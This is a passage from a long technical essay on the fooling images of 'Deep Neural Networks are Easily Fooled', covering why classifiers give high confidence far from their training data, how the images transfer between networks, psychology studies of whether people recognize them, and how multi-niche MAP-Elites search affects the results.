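p(banana|X) = 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹³) ≈ 99.99%

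That answer is correct if the image must belong to one of the two categories. But p(X) is about 5 in ten billion, so the pattern almost never appears in either. If a common view of a banana appears in one in a thousand banana photographs, its p(X) is about a million times as high. A system with access to p(X) could discount the 99.99% because p(X) is so low, but a discriminative model can't do this because it has only the ratio.

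This also explains why parts of an object are enough for a high score. The classifier may distinguish starfish from the other categories largely by orange on blue. If it could sort its training photographs without counting arms, it doesn't need to check for five, and the search won't favour arms that don't raise the score. A CPPN also starts from simple images, so it is likely to produce a patch of the right colours before it produces a whole animal.

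Once such an image holds its niche at 99%, its score can keep rising without the image becoming more lifelike. To go from 99% to 99.99%, its lead over the other categories combined must grow by another 4.6 in log-odds. Adding more of the same texture could achieve that just as well as improving the outline.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and in 2014 the researchers could test only part of it. Their evidence supports the claim that the images contain features that separate one class from others, but they couldn't test whether a generative model, which estimates p(X), would have rejected the images. They noted that the generative models of the day did not cope well with images as large and varied as ImageNet's, so they said only that such a model may be harder to fool.

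### High confidence far from any photograph

A discriminative model divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each category, with boundaries where two categories score equally. The training photographs occupy only a tiny part of each region. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* argues that an image can lie deep inside a region and still be far from any photograph.

A classifier with a single input can show the effect. Let x be some measurement of a picture, and suppose that photographs of basketballs have x near 1 and photographs of bananas have x near −1. Training might produce a rule in which the raw score for basketball minus the raw score for banana equals 4x. This rule separates the training data well. Its confidence in basketball is about 98% at x = 1, where the basketball photographs are, and rises to 99.9994% at x = 3, where there are no photographs.

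Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that the same thing happens in a large family of deep networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a node that passes on positive signals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If you know which nodes are positive for a given input, the whole network reduces to a linear formula for each raw score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets out how this works. The network cuts the space of inputs into a finite number of pieces with flat sides, and within piece l its scores are

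f(x) = V_l · x + a_l

where V_l is a table of weights and a_l a list of constants.

An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers crosses from piece to piece, but there are only finitely many pieces, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every raw score changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows. Unless the scores of the two leading categories rise at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit, and the softmax turns that gap into a confidence approaching 100%. Hein and colleagues conclude that these networks almost always give high-confidence answers far from their training data.

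The theorem doesn't fully explain the evolved images. Pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and according to the survey this puts arbitrarily high confidence out of reach. The theorem also assumes that the network is linear within each piece. The digit classifier fits this assumption, since the version supplied with Caffe uses ReLUs. AlexNet uses them too, but it also has a step that divides each signal by an amount that depends on nearby signals, so it isn't linear within each piece. The theorem does show that high confidence on unfamiliar inputs is normal for piecewise linear networks and doesn't require a fault in the training.

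Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, but a large number of pixels can partly substitute for distance in the theorem. The fooling paper cites work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who traced large regions of high confidence to nearly linear behaviour combined with a very large number of inputs. Each crop that AlexNet scores contains 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values. Suppose that, for small changes, one category's lead is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of plus or minus 0.01. If every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 0.01 in the direction that increases the lead, the lead grows by 154,587 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. This is more than the 11.5 needed for 99% confidence against 999 tied rivals, even though no single pixel has visibly changed.

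AlexNet is not a weighted sum, so the figures are only an illustration, but they help explain why it accepts static. Thousands of tiny contributions across an image can add up to a high score for "lion", even though a person sees only noise. The CPPN images are different, because their colours and textures are often visible and make some sense once one knows the label.

### Do other networks accept the same images?

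The researchers gave images evolved for one network to another to test why the first had accepted them. The second network should reject the images if they exploited accidental quirks of the first network's weights. But any network trained on the same photographs should accept most of them if they depended entirely on features that separate the categories in those photographs.

The two networks in the first test had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. The second test used AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs but were trained on the same photographs. The ranges below cover both directions, and all the figures come from the supplement to the fooling paper.

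| Pair of networks | Same top label | Same top label, with at least 99% from both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two ImageNet networks of one design | 62.8% and 65.9% | 5.0% and 7.2% |
| Two digit networks of one design | 43.3% and 48.7% | 27.3% and 27.3% |
| AlexNet and GoogLeNet | 17.3% and 20.7% | not reported |

With a thousand categories, two networks that chose labels at random would agree on 0.1% of the images. Even the lowest agreement rate for ImageNet is more than 150 times that, so the images must contain something that independently trained networks have both learned. The clearest examples were the digits 9, 6 and 2. Separate runs of evolution produced similar designs for them, which scored at least 99% with both digit networks.

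Among the ImageNet images that two networks of the same design labeled identically, an average of 96.6% received a higher confidence score from the network they had evolved for. The search had found features that both networks use, then adjusted the images to suit one network's particular weights.

Changing the network's architecture reduced agreement from nearly two thirds to about a fifth, although the training photographs were the same. So the features a network relies on depend on its architecture as well as the photographs. A simple version of the discriminative account, in which the search merely uncovers whatever separates the categories in the data, would have predicted more agreement. The account could still be right if different networks can learn different ways of separating the same photographs. That is plausible, since different runs produced different image designs even for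 a single network.

The test probably understates how much the two networks share, because it counts a switch from one spaniel to another as a failure to transfer, even though both networks may be responding to the same doglike texture. It also covers all the evolved images, including any that really do look like a strawberry or a bagel, which should transfer because both classifiers can recognize those objects. The supplement doesn't report the recognizable images separately, so the transfer rate for exploits alone could be lower than the table suggests.

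Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, ran a more informal test, which David Berreby described in Nautilus in 2015. George pointed Spotter, a phone app that identified objects with a neural network, at the wavy lines that had scored as a starfish. The app also labelled them a starfish. His photograph differed from the original in lighting and angle and included some of the surrounding paper, so the result cannot have depended on exact pixel values. However, the test covered only one image and one app, and a pattern with a starfish's colours is more likely than most to still be recognised after such changes.

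Clune told Nautilus that "these neural networks all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", and that they count many things as school buses that no person would. The transfer figures support his claim fairly well for networks that share a design. But "all" is too strong, because AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave different labels to about four in five of the images.

All these networks date from 2014 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the CPPN images on classifiers from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how many of the original starfish, baseballs and remote controls a current classifier would accept. A fair retest would also have to evolve new images against the newer classifier. Images evolved for AlexNet lost most of their labels on GoogLeNet, which alone did not show that GoogLeNet was hard to fool.

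## What share of the high-scoring images do people recognize?

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives no figure, because Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune judged for themselves what people would recognize. They printed several evolved images next to photographs from the matching category to show that some do resemble it. But they picked those pairs for the resemblance, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common such resemblance is.

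Other descriptions are just as vague. Lehman and colleagues wrote that many of the images from the 2015 innovation engine resembled creative depictions of real objects, but with a thousand categories, "many" could mean 50 images or 500. Vice called two examples, a skull and a butterfly, immediately recognizable.

Psychologists later showed some of the images from the fooling paper to volunteers online. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people agreed with the classifier surprisingly well. Adversarial images are images made to draw a wrong or absurd answer from a classifier. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed those answers, ran five new experiments and found the agreement weak. Much of the dispute is about how to count the answers and what qualifies as recognizing an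 image.

### Three tests of recognition

In free naming, a person says what an image shows without being given a list of answers. This is closest to the everyday meaning of "recognize", and it is strict. Someone who calls the bagel image a doughnut is nearly right, and the experimenter has to decide whether to count the answer as correct. Few people could name a Blenheim spaniel even from a good photograph, so a fair test would include real photographs for comparison.

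In a multiple-choice test, people only have to pick the label that fits best from a list, so they can choose correctly even when that label fits poorly. How much the list helps depends on the wrong answers. Matching a golden disc to "bagel" is easy when the only alternative is "computer keyboard", and much harder when the alternative is "pretzel".

The most lenient test is to tell people the category and ask whether they can see it. The fooling paper relied on this test when it said that the label often makes clear what the classifier responded to. But people can find a resemblance to almost anything in a vague enough picture. An experimenter could check for this by giving some people a false label and counting how many also see a resemblance. Neither psychology paper includes such a test.

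The evolved starfish image would probably score very differently on the three tests. Few people would call it a starfish unprompted, but most would choose "starfish" over "remote control" because the image is orange and blue. Once they knew the category, nearly everyone could point to the colours as a resemblance.

### Correcting for guesses

Some correct answers in a multiple-choice test are luck. Suppose a person knows the answer for a fraction k of the images and picks at random among m labels for the rest. The expected fraction of correct answers, p, is then

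p = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With two labels and 74% of answers correct, k is (0.74 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.48. So a person who scores 74% may know only about 48% of the answers and guess the other 52%, getting half of those right.

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or have no idea, but with these images they are often somewhere in between. Suppose a round orange shape lets someone narrow 48 possible labels down to 12, and they have no preference among the 12. If they choose between the right label and one random wrong label, the wrong one falls outside the 12 in 36 cases out of 47, and they answer correctly. In the other 11 cases they guess, and are right half the time. They get about 88% right overall, and the formula gives k = 77%. If the same person chooses from all 48 labels, they are right one time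 in 12, or about 8%, and the formula gives k = 6%.

The person sees the same thing in the image both times, so a steep fall in k as the list gets longer suggests that people are ruling out labels rather than recognizing objects.

### Guessing what the machine said

Zhou and Firestone recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the participants about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. The machine was AlexNet, and the pictures were 48 CPPN images from the fooling paper, with labels such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". Zhou and Firestone don't explain how they chose the 48.

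A separate group of 200 people took part in each of the four experiments with these images, and each person saw all 48. The researchers dropped anyone who didn't finish or whose median response time was under a second. That left 161 to 185 people per experiment.

In the easiest version, people chose between AlexNet's label and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time (95% confidence interval: 72.9% to 75.5%) and tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 images.

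Matching "bagel" to a golden blob may only require noticing the colour, so Zhou and Firestone next used AlexNet's second choice as the wrong answer. For the golden blob, this was "pretzel". People still tended to pick AlexNet's first choice, but now for only 71% of the images.

In a third version, all 48 labels appeared at once. Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of people picked AlexNet's label more often than chance would predict, and that people did so for 79% of the images. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% if people had picked at random. A fourth group saw the same images and labels but was asked "What is this?" instead of being asked to guess a machine's answer. The results were similar, with above-chance agreement for 90% of people and 81% of images.

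The fourth version is the closest to free naming, but people still had to pick from a list. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants recognized most of the images in the sense of quickly and spontaneously matching them to a known object. They also doubt that people could easily name the categories without some idea of the options.

Zhou and Firestone compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog, although nobody takes it for one. A classifier can't make that distinction, because it has to pick the best label from its list, as the volunteers did. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and classifiers associate some of the same features with the same labels. That can be true even if people recognize hardly any of the images, so the result is less encouraging for an innovation engine than the percentages suggest.

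### Counting answers instead of people

Dujmović and colleagues objected to the way these percentages measure agreement. The 88% is the share of people who beat chance. Someone who guesses blindly on 48 images with 48 labels gets one right on average, so a person with only two right answers counted as agreeing with AlexNet. Half of the people with exactly one right answer counted too.

To show how generous this is, they worked out the result for participants wearing blindfolds. The probability that such a person gets exactly r answers right is

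P(r) = C(48, r) · (1/48)^r · (47/48)^(48 − r)

where C(48, r) is the number of ways to choose r images out of 48. This gives 37.2% for exactly one right answer and about 26.4% for two or more. Half of 37.2% plus 26.4% is 45%. So the measure would report that 45% of people agree with AlexNet even if none of them could see the images.

Dujmović and colleagues grant that the method is a reasonable way to test whether people do better than chance. To measure how much better, they averaged the number of matching answers. With 48 labels to choose from, a typical person chose the same label as AlexNet for about five of 48 images. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on 24 or more.

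The averages below come from their reanalysis, and the last column applies the correction for guessing:

| Labels on offer | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| AlexNet's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| All 48, "guess the machine's answer" | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| All 48, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |

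All four rows cover the same 48 images, but the last column falls from 48% to 8%. It would stay roughly constant if people had recognized some images and had no idea what the others were. The drop suggests that people mostly used colour and shape to rule out labels.

Agreement also varied a great deal between images. It was very high for the chain-link fence, which Dujmović and colleagues say simply depicts a fence. It was lower, but still above chance, for the computer keyboard, with its repeating rectangles. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

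This last count seems to contradict Zhou and Firestone, who found that 79% of the images, or 38, were above chance. The counts probably differ because Zhou and Firestone included every image that scored above 1 in 48, however slightly, whereas Dujmović and colleagues seem to have required a statistically significant margin.

For most images, people's answers were spread fairly evenly over the labels. When people guessed the machine's answer, AlexNet's label was on average the ninth most popular of 48, and it was the single most popular answer for 12 images. When they said what the image was, AlexNet's label was tenth on average and the single most popular answer for 10 images.

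### Wrong answers that also fit

If people relied on colour and shape, they should do worse when all the labels share the image's colour or shape. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 images, all of which the classifier had labelled with more than 99% confidence. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website similar to Mechanical Turk, and offered four labels for each image.

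Half of the participants chose between the classifier's label and three random labels from the set of 48. The other half chose between the classifier's label and three labels from the full ImageNet list, which the researchers picked because those labels shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the classifier labelled one image containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

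People chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random, but only 28.5% when the other labels also fitted the image. Guessing would give 25%, and corrected for that, the figures are 33% and 5%.

The researchers chose the labels by eye to be tempting, which lowers the score just as random labels raise it. But anyone who saw a photograph of a volcano would still choose "volcano" over "table lamp". The classifier also had all of these labels to choose from, and it gave more than 99% confidence to one of them. People seem to be able to narrow an orange curve down to things that glow or burn, but not to any one of them. Their score of 28.5% is significantly above chance, so the images do give them a little information about the label.

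Dujmović and colleagues then asked whether some categories are easy to recognize whichever image represents them. The fooling paper had five images for each category, and Zhou and Firestone had used one of them. In a preliminary study, 100 people looked at all five images for each of ten categories and picked the one most like the category and the one least like it. New groups of 100 then took a test that offered four labels for each image, with the wrong labels chosen at random. One group saw the best images and the other saw the worst.

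The classifier was equally confident about the best and worst images, but the group shown the best images did far better than chance, while the group shown the worst did significantly worse than chance. The worst images must therefore have looked more like some of the wrong answers.

MAP-Elites compares only confidence scores, so a niche's champion can be either recognizable or unrecognizable, and the share of recognizable champions could vary from run to run. A person who looked through several archives and kept the most recognizable image for each category should get a higher share than a typical run produces.

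### Static images

Zhou and Firestone also tested eight directly encoded images, which look like television static. People saw all eight at once. Each label then appeared in turn with five ImageNet photographs of that category, and people picked the image that matched best. The 167 people left after exclusions agreed with AlexNet 29% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Corrected for chance, the figure is 19%. For six of the eight images, the most common match was the same as AlexNet's.

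People did surprisingly well for images that look like static. Zhou and Firestone mention that a close look often reveals a small object near the middle of these images. They also found that people did better on later trials, and suggest that familiarity with such images helps. Some of the improvement could simply come from elimination, since someone who has confidently matched a few of the eight images has fewer left to choose from.

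Zhou and Firestone use the static images to question what a classifier's confidence means. If each participant's choice counted as a vote and the votes went through a softmax, the crowd might look very confident too. For example, if 16 people chose one label, 10 chose the runner-up, and the rest spread their votes thinly over other labels, the leading label would get more than 99%, because exp(16 − 10) is about 403. A classifier's 99% could therefore reflect evidence similar to a small lead among people.

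However, a softmax increases the lead of whichever label is ahead. It would favour AlexNet's label for six of the eight static images, but for at most 12 of the 48 CPPN images when people had the full list. For most of the rest, the crowd would be confident in a different label.

The static test used photographs as a guide, so its 19% can't be compared with the 8% for CPPN images. Dujmović and colleagues tested both kinds in the same format, showing one image at a time with ten fixed labels. Their 198 participants agreed with the classifier more often on CPPN images than on static ones. Average agreement on images evolved for the ImageNet classifier was about 26%, or 18% after correcting for the 10% expected by chance. For images evolved for the digit classifier, agreement was barely above chance on CPPN images and no better than chance on static ones.

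They also made new static without evolution. Starting from random pixels, they followed the gradient until AlexNet, or a later network called ResNet-18, gave the target category more than 99% confidence. They then showed 200 people three of these images at a time, with a label and five photographs, and asked which image matched the label. People did no better than chance for either network, and no individual image scored significantly above chance.

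So the share of recognizable images depends on how a program makes them, and it can be about zero even under a lenient test. The gradient ascent images may differ from the evolved static because gradient ascent changes every pixel at once and so doesn't need to build up anything visible. Neither paper tested this explanation.

### Images that fool many networks

Features that many networks respond to might also be the ones people notice. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues took 10,000 evolved images from ten runs, supplied by Nguyen, and selected 20 that at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. The networks included AlexNet and GoogLeNet, as well as newer designs such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, so at least some of the evolved images also fool networks that did not exist in 2014.

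Images that many networks agreed on were no clearer to people. Participants again did well when the wrong labels were random, but scored below chance when the wrong labels also fitted the image. In that harder version, two randomly chosen networks gave an image the same label more than 90% of the time, while a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks, so they did see something in the images, but usually not what the networks' labels described.

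These 20 images can't be used to estimate what share of high-scoring images people recognize, because Dujmović had looked through the candidates and removed any that simply depicted their category. This was sensible for a study of images that fool classifiers, but it took out the images that an innovation engine is supposed to produce, and the paper doesn't give the number he removed.

This experiment came closest to testing whether people could name the images without being given options. To find plausible wrong labels, the researchers first asked 20 people to suggest three names of their own for each image. They didn't report how many of these names matched the classifier's label.

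### A prize for art

The three researchers also entered some of their CPPN images in a University of Wyoming art contest, the 40th Annual Juried Student Exhibition. According to *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the contest accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. The images won an award, and the university's art museum displayed them.

The jury valued the images it saw, but its decision doesn't show that the jurors could tell which category each image belonged to, since abstract pictures can win prizes too. The researchers didn't claim that it did, since they had entered the contest to find out whether the images could be considered art.

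Science Gallery Dublin's *The Innovation Engine* describes a 2015 installation by the artist Frederik De Wilde, with Clune and Nguyen, that let visitors explore a neural network on a touchscreen. The gallery warned that visitors would often not recognize images that the network appeared to recognize, and presented this as a demonstration of the limits of machine comprehension.

### How far the numbers go

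The 48 CPPN images that Zhou and Firestone used are the best basis for an estimate. To turn people's answers into a share of images, one has to decide how many people must agree with the classifier before an image counts as recognizable.

When votes are spread widely over 48 labels, the most popular label may have only a small share of them, so it seems more natural to require a majority. On average, people gave just under five answers that matched AlexNet's. If a majority had agreed with AlexNet on ten images, those ten alone would have produced an average of more than five matching answers per person. So at most nine images, or 19%, can have had a majority. The true number is probably lower, because nine would be possible only if people almost never agreed with AlexNet on the other images.

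| What it takes to count as recognizable | Share of the 48 images |
|---|---:|
| People tend to prefer the label to a random one | 94% |
| People tend to prefer the label to AlexNet's second choice | 71% |
| The label is the most popular of 48 | 21% to 25% |
| A majority choose the label from 48 | at most 19% |
| A majority name the category without a list | not measured |

The first row comes closest to measuring whether people see a resemblance once they know the label, with a random label as a control. The last row best matches the everyday meaning of "recognize". Its figure should be lower than the one in the row above, because people are unlikely to do better without the list.

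These shares may not apply to all thousand categories. The 48 images include the chain-link fence, the computer keyboard and the bagel, three of the eight images that *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* singled out for resembling their category. The full archive would need dozens of such images to match that rate, which seems unlikely. At least ten of the 48 had confidence scores above 99%, well above the median of 88% for all champions. Lehman and colleagues later found a link between confidence and recognizability in 3D objects. If the same link holds for flat images, the niches with low scores, such as the dog breeds, would lower the overall share.

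The sample is also small. Even if Zhou and Firestone had drawn the 48 images at random, 12 successes would be compatible with a true share from about 15% to 39%. And all the images come from the fooling paper's experiments, not from the separate runs of the 2015 innovation engine.

The evidence therefore best supports a share of about a fifth to a quarter for these 48 images, if an image counts as recognizable when people choose its label more often than any of the other 47. Stricter tests give a lower share. Neither the fooling paper nor the two psychology papers measured the share across all thousand categories, but doing so would not require a large study. With a random sample of 400 champions from the archives, an estimate near 25% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Asking people to name the images without a list of labels would show how many they recognize without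 help.

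## Does searching a thousand categories at once change the mix?

All 48 images behind that estimate came from runs that searched many categories at once. Neither group of psychologists tested images from single-class evolution, the control in which each search optimizes the score of one category, so the estimate can't show whether the extra categories helped.

Extra niches might raise the scores, widen the variety of images or increase the share that people recognize, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, an archive's median confidence could rise from 60% to 90% just because its exploits had improved. An archive could also hold a thousand very different images that nobody can name.

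### Do more niches raise the scores?

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune thought that searching a thousand categories at once would change the mix, and they tested the idea by comparing MAP-Elites with single-class evolution. The subtitle of their 2015 paper on the innovation engine includes "improved stochastic optimization", meaning better results from searches that rely on random changes.

The strength of the evidence from such a comparison depends on how much computation each method gets. The classifier returns all thousand confidences in one pass, so MAP-Elites can compare a child with the current best image in every niche after scoring it once. Single-class evolution uses only one of those confidences.

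Suppose a MAP-Elites run breeds 500,000 children, 100 in each of 5,000 generations. The program picks parents at random, so each of the thousand champions becomes a parent about 500 times. A search of the same length for bananas alone would breed all 500,000 children from its own earlier attempts. It would have a thousand times as many direct tries at the banana niche, so if MAP-Elites still produced a better banana image, the images in other niches must have helped.

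But a thousand single-class searches of that length would take a thousand times as much computation as the one MAP-Elites run. At roughly 12,000 core-hours per run, the estimate for the fooling paper's experiments, that is about 12 million core-hours. If the single-class searches together got only as much computation as the MAP-Elites run, each could breed only 500 children, or five generations. Their CPPNs start without hidden nodes and would barely have time to grow any, so most champions would still be simple ramps and stripes. MAP-Elites would probably win that comparison easily, but much of its lead would come from using each pass through the classifier to score an image in all thousand categories.

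Comparing runs of equal length is reasonable for someone who wants one good banana image, but someone who wants the whole archive should compare equal total budgets. To isolate the effect of goal switching, a researcher could run MAP-Elites twice on the same budget and, in the second run, let each child replace only its own parent.

MAP-Elites may not use its own search budget well either. Lehman and colleagues gave each niche a counter that started at 10 and determined its relative chance of supplying the next parent. The counter fell by one whenever a child of that niche's champion replaced nothing, and returned to 10 when a child took over any niche in the archive. This gave more of the search to champions whose offspring were useful somewhere, even in another category. This change raised average confidence more than the broader "dog" niches did.

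### Results that were "unaffected"

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the same three researchers wrote that their results were "unaffected" by using MAP-Elites instead of single-target evolution, which seems to contradict the claim about scores. They noted that they were not showing the data.

The two statements can both be true. The sentence also describes MAP-Elites as more computationally efficient, which suggests that it got similar results with less computation. The fooling paper's main result was that evolution readily finds unrecognizable images that the classifier labels with high confidence. That would still hold if single-class evolution found such images more slowly or with somewhat lower scores. The digits left hardly any room for a difference, since every niche reached 99.99% within 50 generations.

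The statements would conflict if "results" included the median confidence at an equal budget. It's unclear whether it does, so the sentence is weak evidence against a gain in scores. It is slightly better evidence about recognizability, because the researchers had hoped for recognizable images and would probably have noticed if one method had produced many more of them than the other.

Researchers at the University of Oslo built a version of the engine that evolves sounds for 500 categories, then ran a separate search for each of ten of those categories. Contrary to expectations, the single-category runs scored about as well as the many-category runs, and sometimes better, though the scores varied a great deal. The researchers suggest that their narrow choice of ten categories may explain this.

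The single-class runs needed much more complex genomes to reach those scores. So a high score doesn't always require many niches, at least for sounds, but searching many may produce simpler genomes.

### How often a champion comes from another niche

Goal switching, in which a child of one niche's champion takes over another niche, is a direct sign that niches help one another. The University of Oslo reports that 17.9% of new champions in the earlier image experiments arose this way. The rest descended directly from the champion of their own niche.

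That sounds like a modest contribution from the other niches, but it also means that a niche's own champion is by far the best parent for it. Let a be the chance that a child of the niche's own champion beats the record, and b the average chance for a child of any other champion. If the program picks all thousand champions equally often, the share of switches is

s = 999b / (a + 999b)

and therefore

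a/b = 999 · (1 − s)/s

With s = 0.179, a/b is about 4,600, so a mutated image from the banana niche is about 4,600 times more likely to improve on the banana record than one from a randomly chosen other niche. The other niches still produce almost a fifth of the new champions because there are 999 of them.

Niches probably vary widely around the average, since switching between two breeds of spaniel should be much easier than switching from a remote control to a spaniel.

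Most champions could have an ancestor from another category, even though most individual steps stay within one. Every ancestor of a finished image was once a champion, because the program keeps only champions. If a finished image has ten steps from one champion to the next behind it, and each independently had a 17.9% chance of switching category, the probability of at least one switch is 1 − 0.821^10, or about 86%.

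The sound engine switched far more often. Each niche had an average of 34.3 new champions during a run, and 21.7 of them, or 63.2%, came from another niche. The same calculation with 500 niches puts a/b at about 290. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that the sound search was more inventive. One new sound can take several niches at once while the records are still low, and these early changes may make up a large part of a total of only 34.

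Counting switches also can't show that they were necessary. A baseball image whose grandparent was a starfish might have evolved just as easily from an earlier baseball. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) comes closer to showing that switches matter. It introduces MOVE, an algorithm related to MAP-Elites that keeps the best solutions for different subsets of the objectives. When evolving CPPN images with 14 objectives, MOVE beat a simple single-objective baseline with as few as 50 stored images.

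The paper reports that MOVE's performance relied on children that became the best for a different subset of objectives from their parent's. It suggests that such jumps work like an automatic curriculum, in which the search solves easier problems on the way to harder ones without anyone putting them in order. There are 16,383 ways to choose one or more of 14 objectives, so 50 images can cover only a small sample of them. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to require a thousand niches. But better performance on the objectives doesn't show whether people could recognize the images.

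### Evolving a picture that already exists

Most of the evidence for stepping stones comes from searches without them. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, studied this with pictures that they knew a CPPN could draw. They took greyscale images that visitors had bred on Picbreeder, the website with no set target, and made each one the target of a new search. The new searches used the website's encoding and method of growing networks, but a program chose the parents, the population was 150 images instead of 15, and each run could last 30,000 generations.

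The program described each image by the brightness of its pixels and the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For each feature, with value c in the candidate and t in the target, it computed a mismatch:

d(c, t) = 1 − exp(−5 · |c − t|)

The fitness was 1 minus the square of the average mismatch. A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75, which requires an average mismatch below 0.5.

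Woolley and Stanley first checked that this fitness function could guide a search at all. For the simplest target, they supplied the correct network layout and left only the five connection weights to evolve. In 19 of 20 runs the search succeeded, after a median of 135 generations. The main experiment then had to find the layout as well, with 20 runs for each target:

| Target | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in new network | Connections in original |
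|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The size of the original network doesn't explain the failures. The warp needed only 12 connections, and Picbreeder produced it in five generations, but no run came close to it.

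Woolley and Stanley blame the objective itself. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder include images that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye for about seven generations. A program that selects for resemblance to the target discards these images. They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make matters worse, because it would penalize those ancestors more heavily.

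The comparison arguably benefits from hindsight. The skull's 74 generations of 15 images total 1,110 images, against 4.5 million in one automated run. But nobody on Picbreeder set out to breed that skull, so the count should include the images in all the lineages that led elsewhere. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* uses records of 9,758 published images, and visitors averaged slightly more than 20 generations per session. At 15 images per generation, that is about three million images.

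On that rough count, Picbreeder's visitors looked at about two thirds as many images as one automated run did. They found the skull along with thousands of other pictures, while the automated run failed to find its one target. Woolley and Stanley's point still holds, but the advantage is much smaller than the comparison of 1,110 with 4.5 million suggests. They acknowledge that Picbreeder produced the skull only once, and that anyone trying to breed it again from scratch would almost certainly fail.

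Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) later tried recreating Picbreeder images with a quality-diversity search. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* notes that the added exploration helps. This supports using many niches when the goal is one particular picture.

An ImageNet category is an easier goal than one particular image, because the classifier accepts many different images as starfish. Some of them may be only a few mutations away from an orange patch on blue. If the search can reach 99% confidence that way, it doesn't need to evolve a crescent and a doughnut first. Stepping stones could still help it produce a real likeness of a starfish, but that likeness may score no higher than the mutated patch.

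### What the route does to the genome

In the successful runs for the simple image and the crescent, the new networks matched their targets but had roughly four times as many connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley explain that a search for resemblance rewards small local repairs, each of which adds structure, so the network becomes a patchwork. The complex genomes of the single-class sound searches fit this pattern.

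The organization of a genome affects what its offspring look like. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares three CPPN skulls by changing one connection weight at a time. In the skull that people bred on Picbreeder, changing some weights has a meaningful effect, such as opening the mouth or making an eye wink. In a skull trained by gradient descent, the same kind of change wrecks the picture. A third skull, bred by an AI model that chose the parents in place of a person, changes fairly smoothly and remains a skull, but no single weight has such a clear meaning.

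If the skull in the archive has a well-organized genome, a mutation has a decent chance of producing another recognizable skull, perhaps with a different expression, whereas mutating a patchwork genome is more likely to produce a mess. If searching many niches does lead to better-organized genomes, it could indirectly increase the number of recognizable images. However, the comparison covers only one skull of each kind, and neither came from an innovation engine with an ImageNet classifier.

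### Variety within a run and between runs

A MAP-Elites archive obviously contains more variety than a single search for bananas, but it is less clear whether it contains more than a thousand separate searches would produce.

Results for lizards and toy dogs in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* suggest that searching a thousand categories at once may produce less varied images. The highest-scoring images for related categories looked alike within a run but differed between runs. The researchers attribute the similarity within a run to shared ancestry. Once an image scores well for one kind of lizard, slightly altered copies can become the best images for other kinds.

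Separate searches would share no ancestors. Independent runs found different designs for the same lizards, so three single-class searches for three lizards would probably not all find the same design. Goal switching saves work by reusing a good design, but this makes neighbouring niches more alike.

MAP-Elites also keeps only one image per category. If a run finds two unrelated designs for a starfish, both at 99%, it discards whichever scores slightly lower, unless that image leads in another category. One has to repeat the run to see several designs. The fooling paper got its five images for each category this way, and people found some of them much easier to match to the label than others.

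Repeating a run doesn't always add variety. In the digit runs, images the classifier labelled as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Similar features appeared in 50 other runs. A classifier with ten categories may rely on only a few features to separate them, so independent searches keep finding the same ones. With a thousand categories, there seem to be more ways to reach a high score.

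None of these observations comes from measuring variety under both conditions. That would require a definition of variety that does not count every frame of static as new. It would also require separating differences between categories, which a longer list of niches encourages, from differences between images of the same category, which the archive cannot store.

### Does the recognizable share rise?

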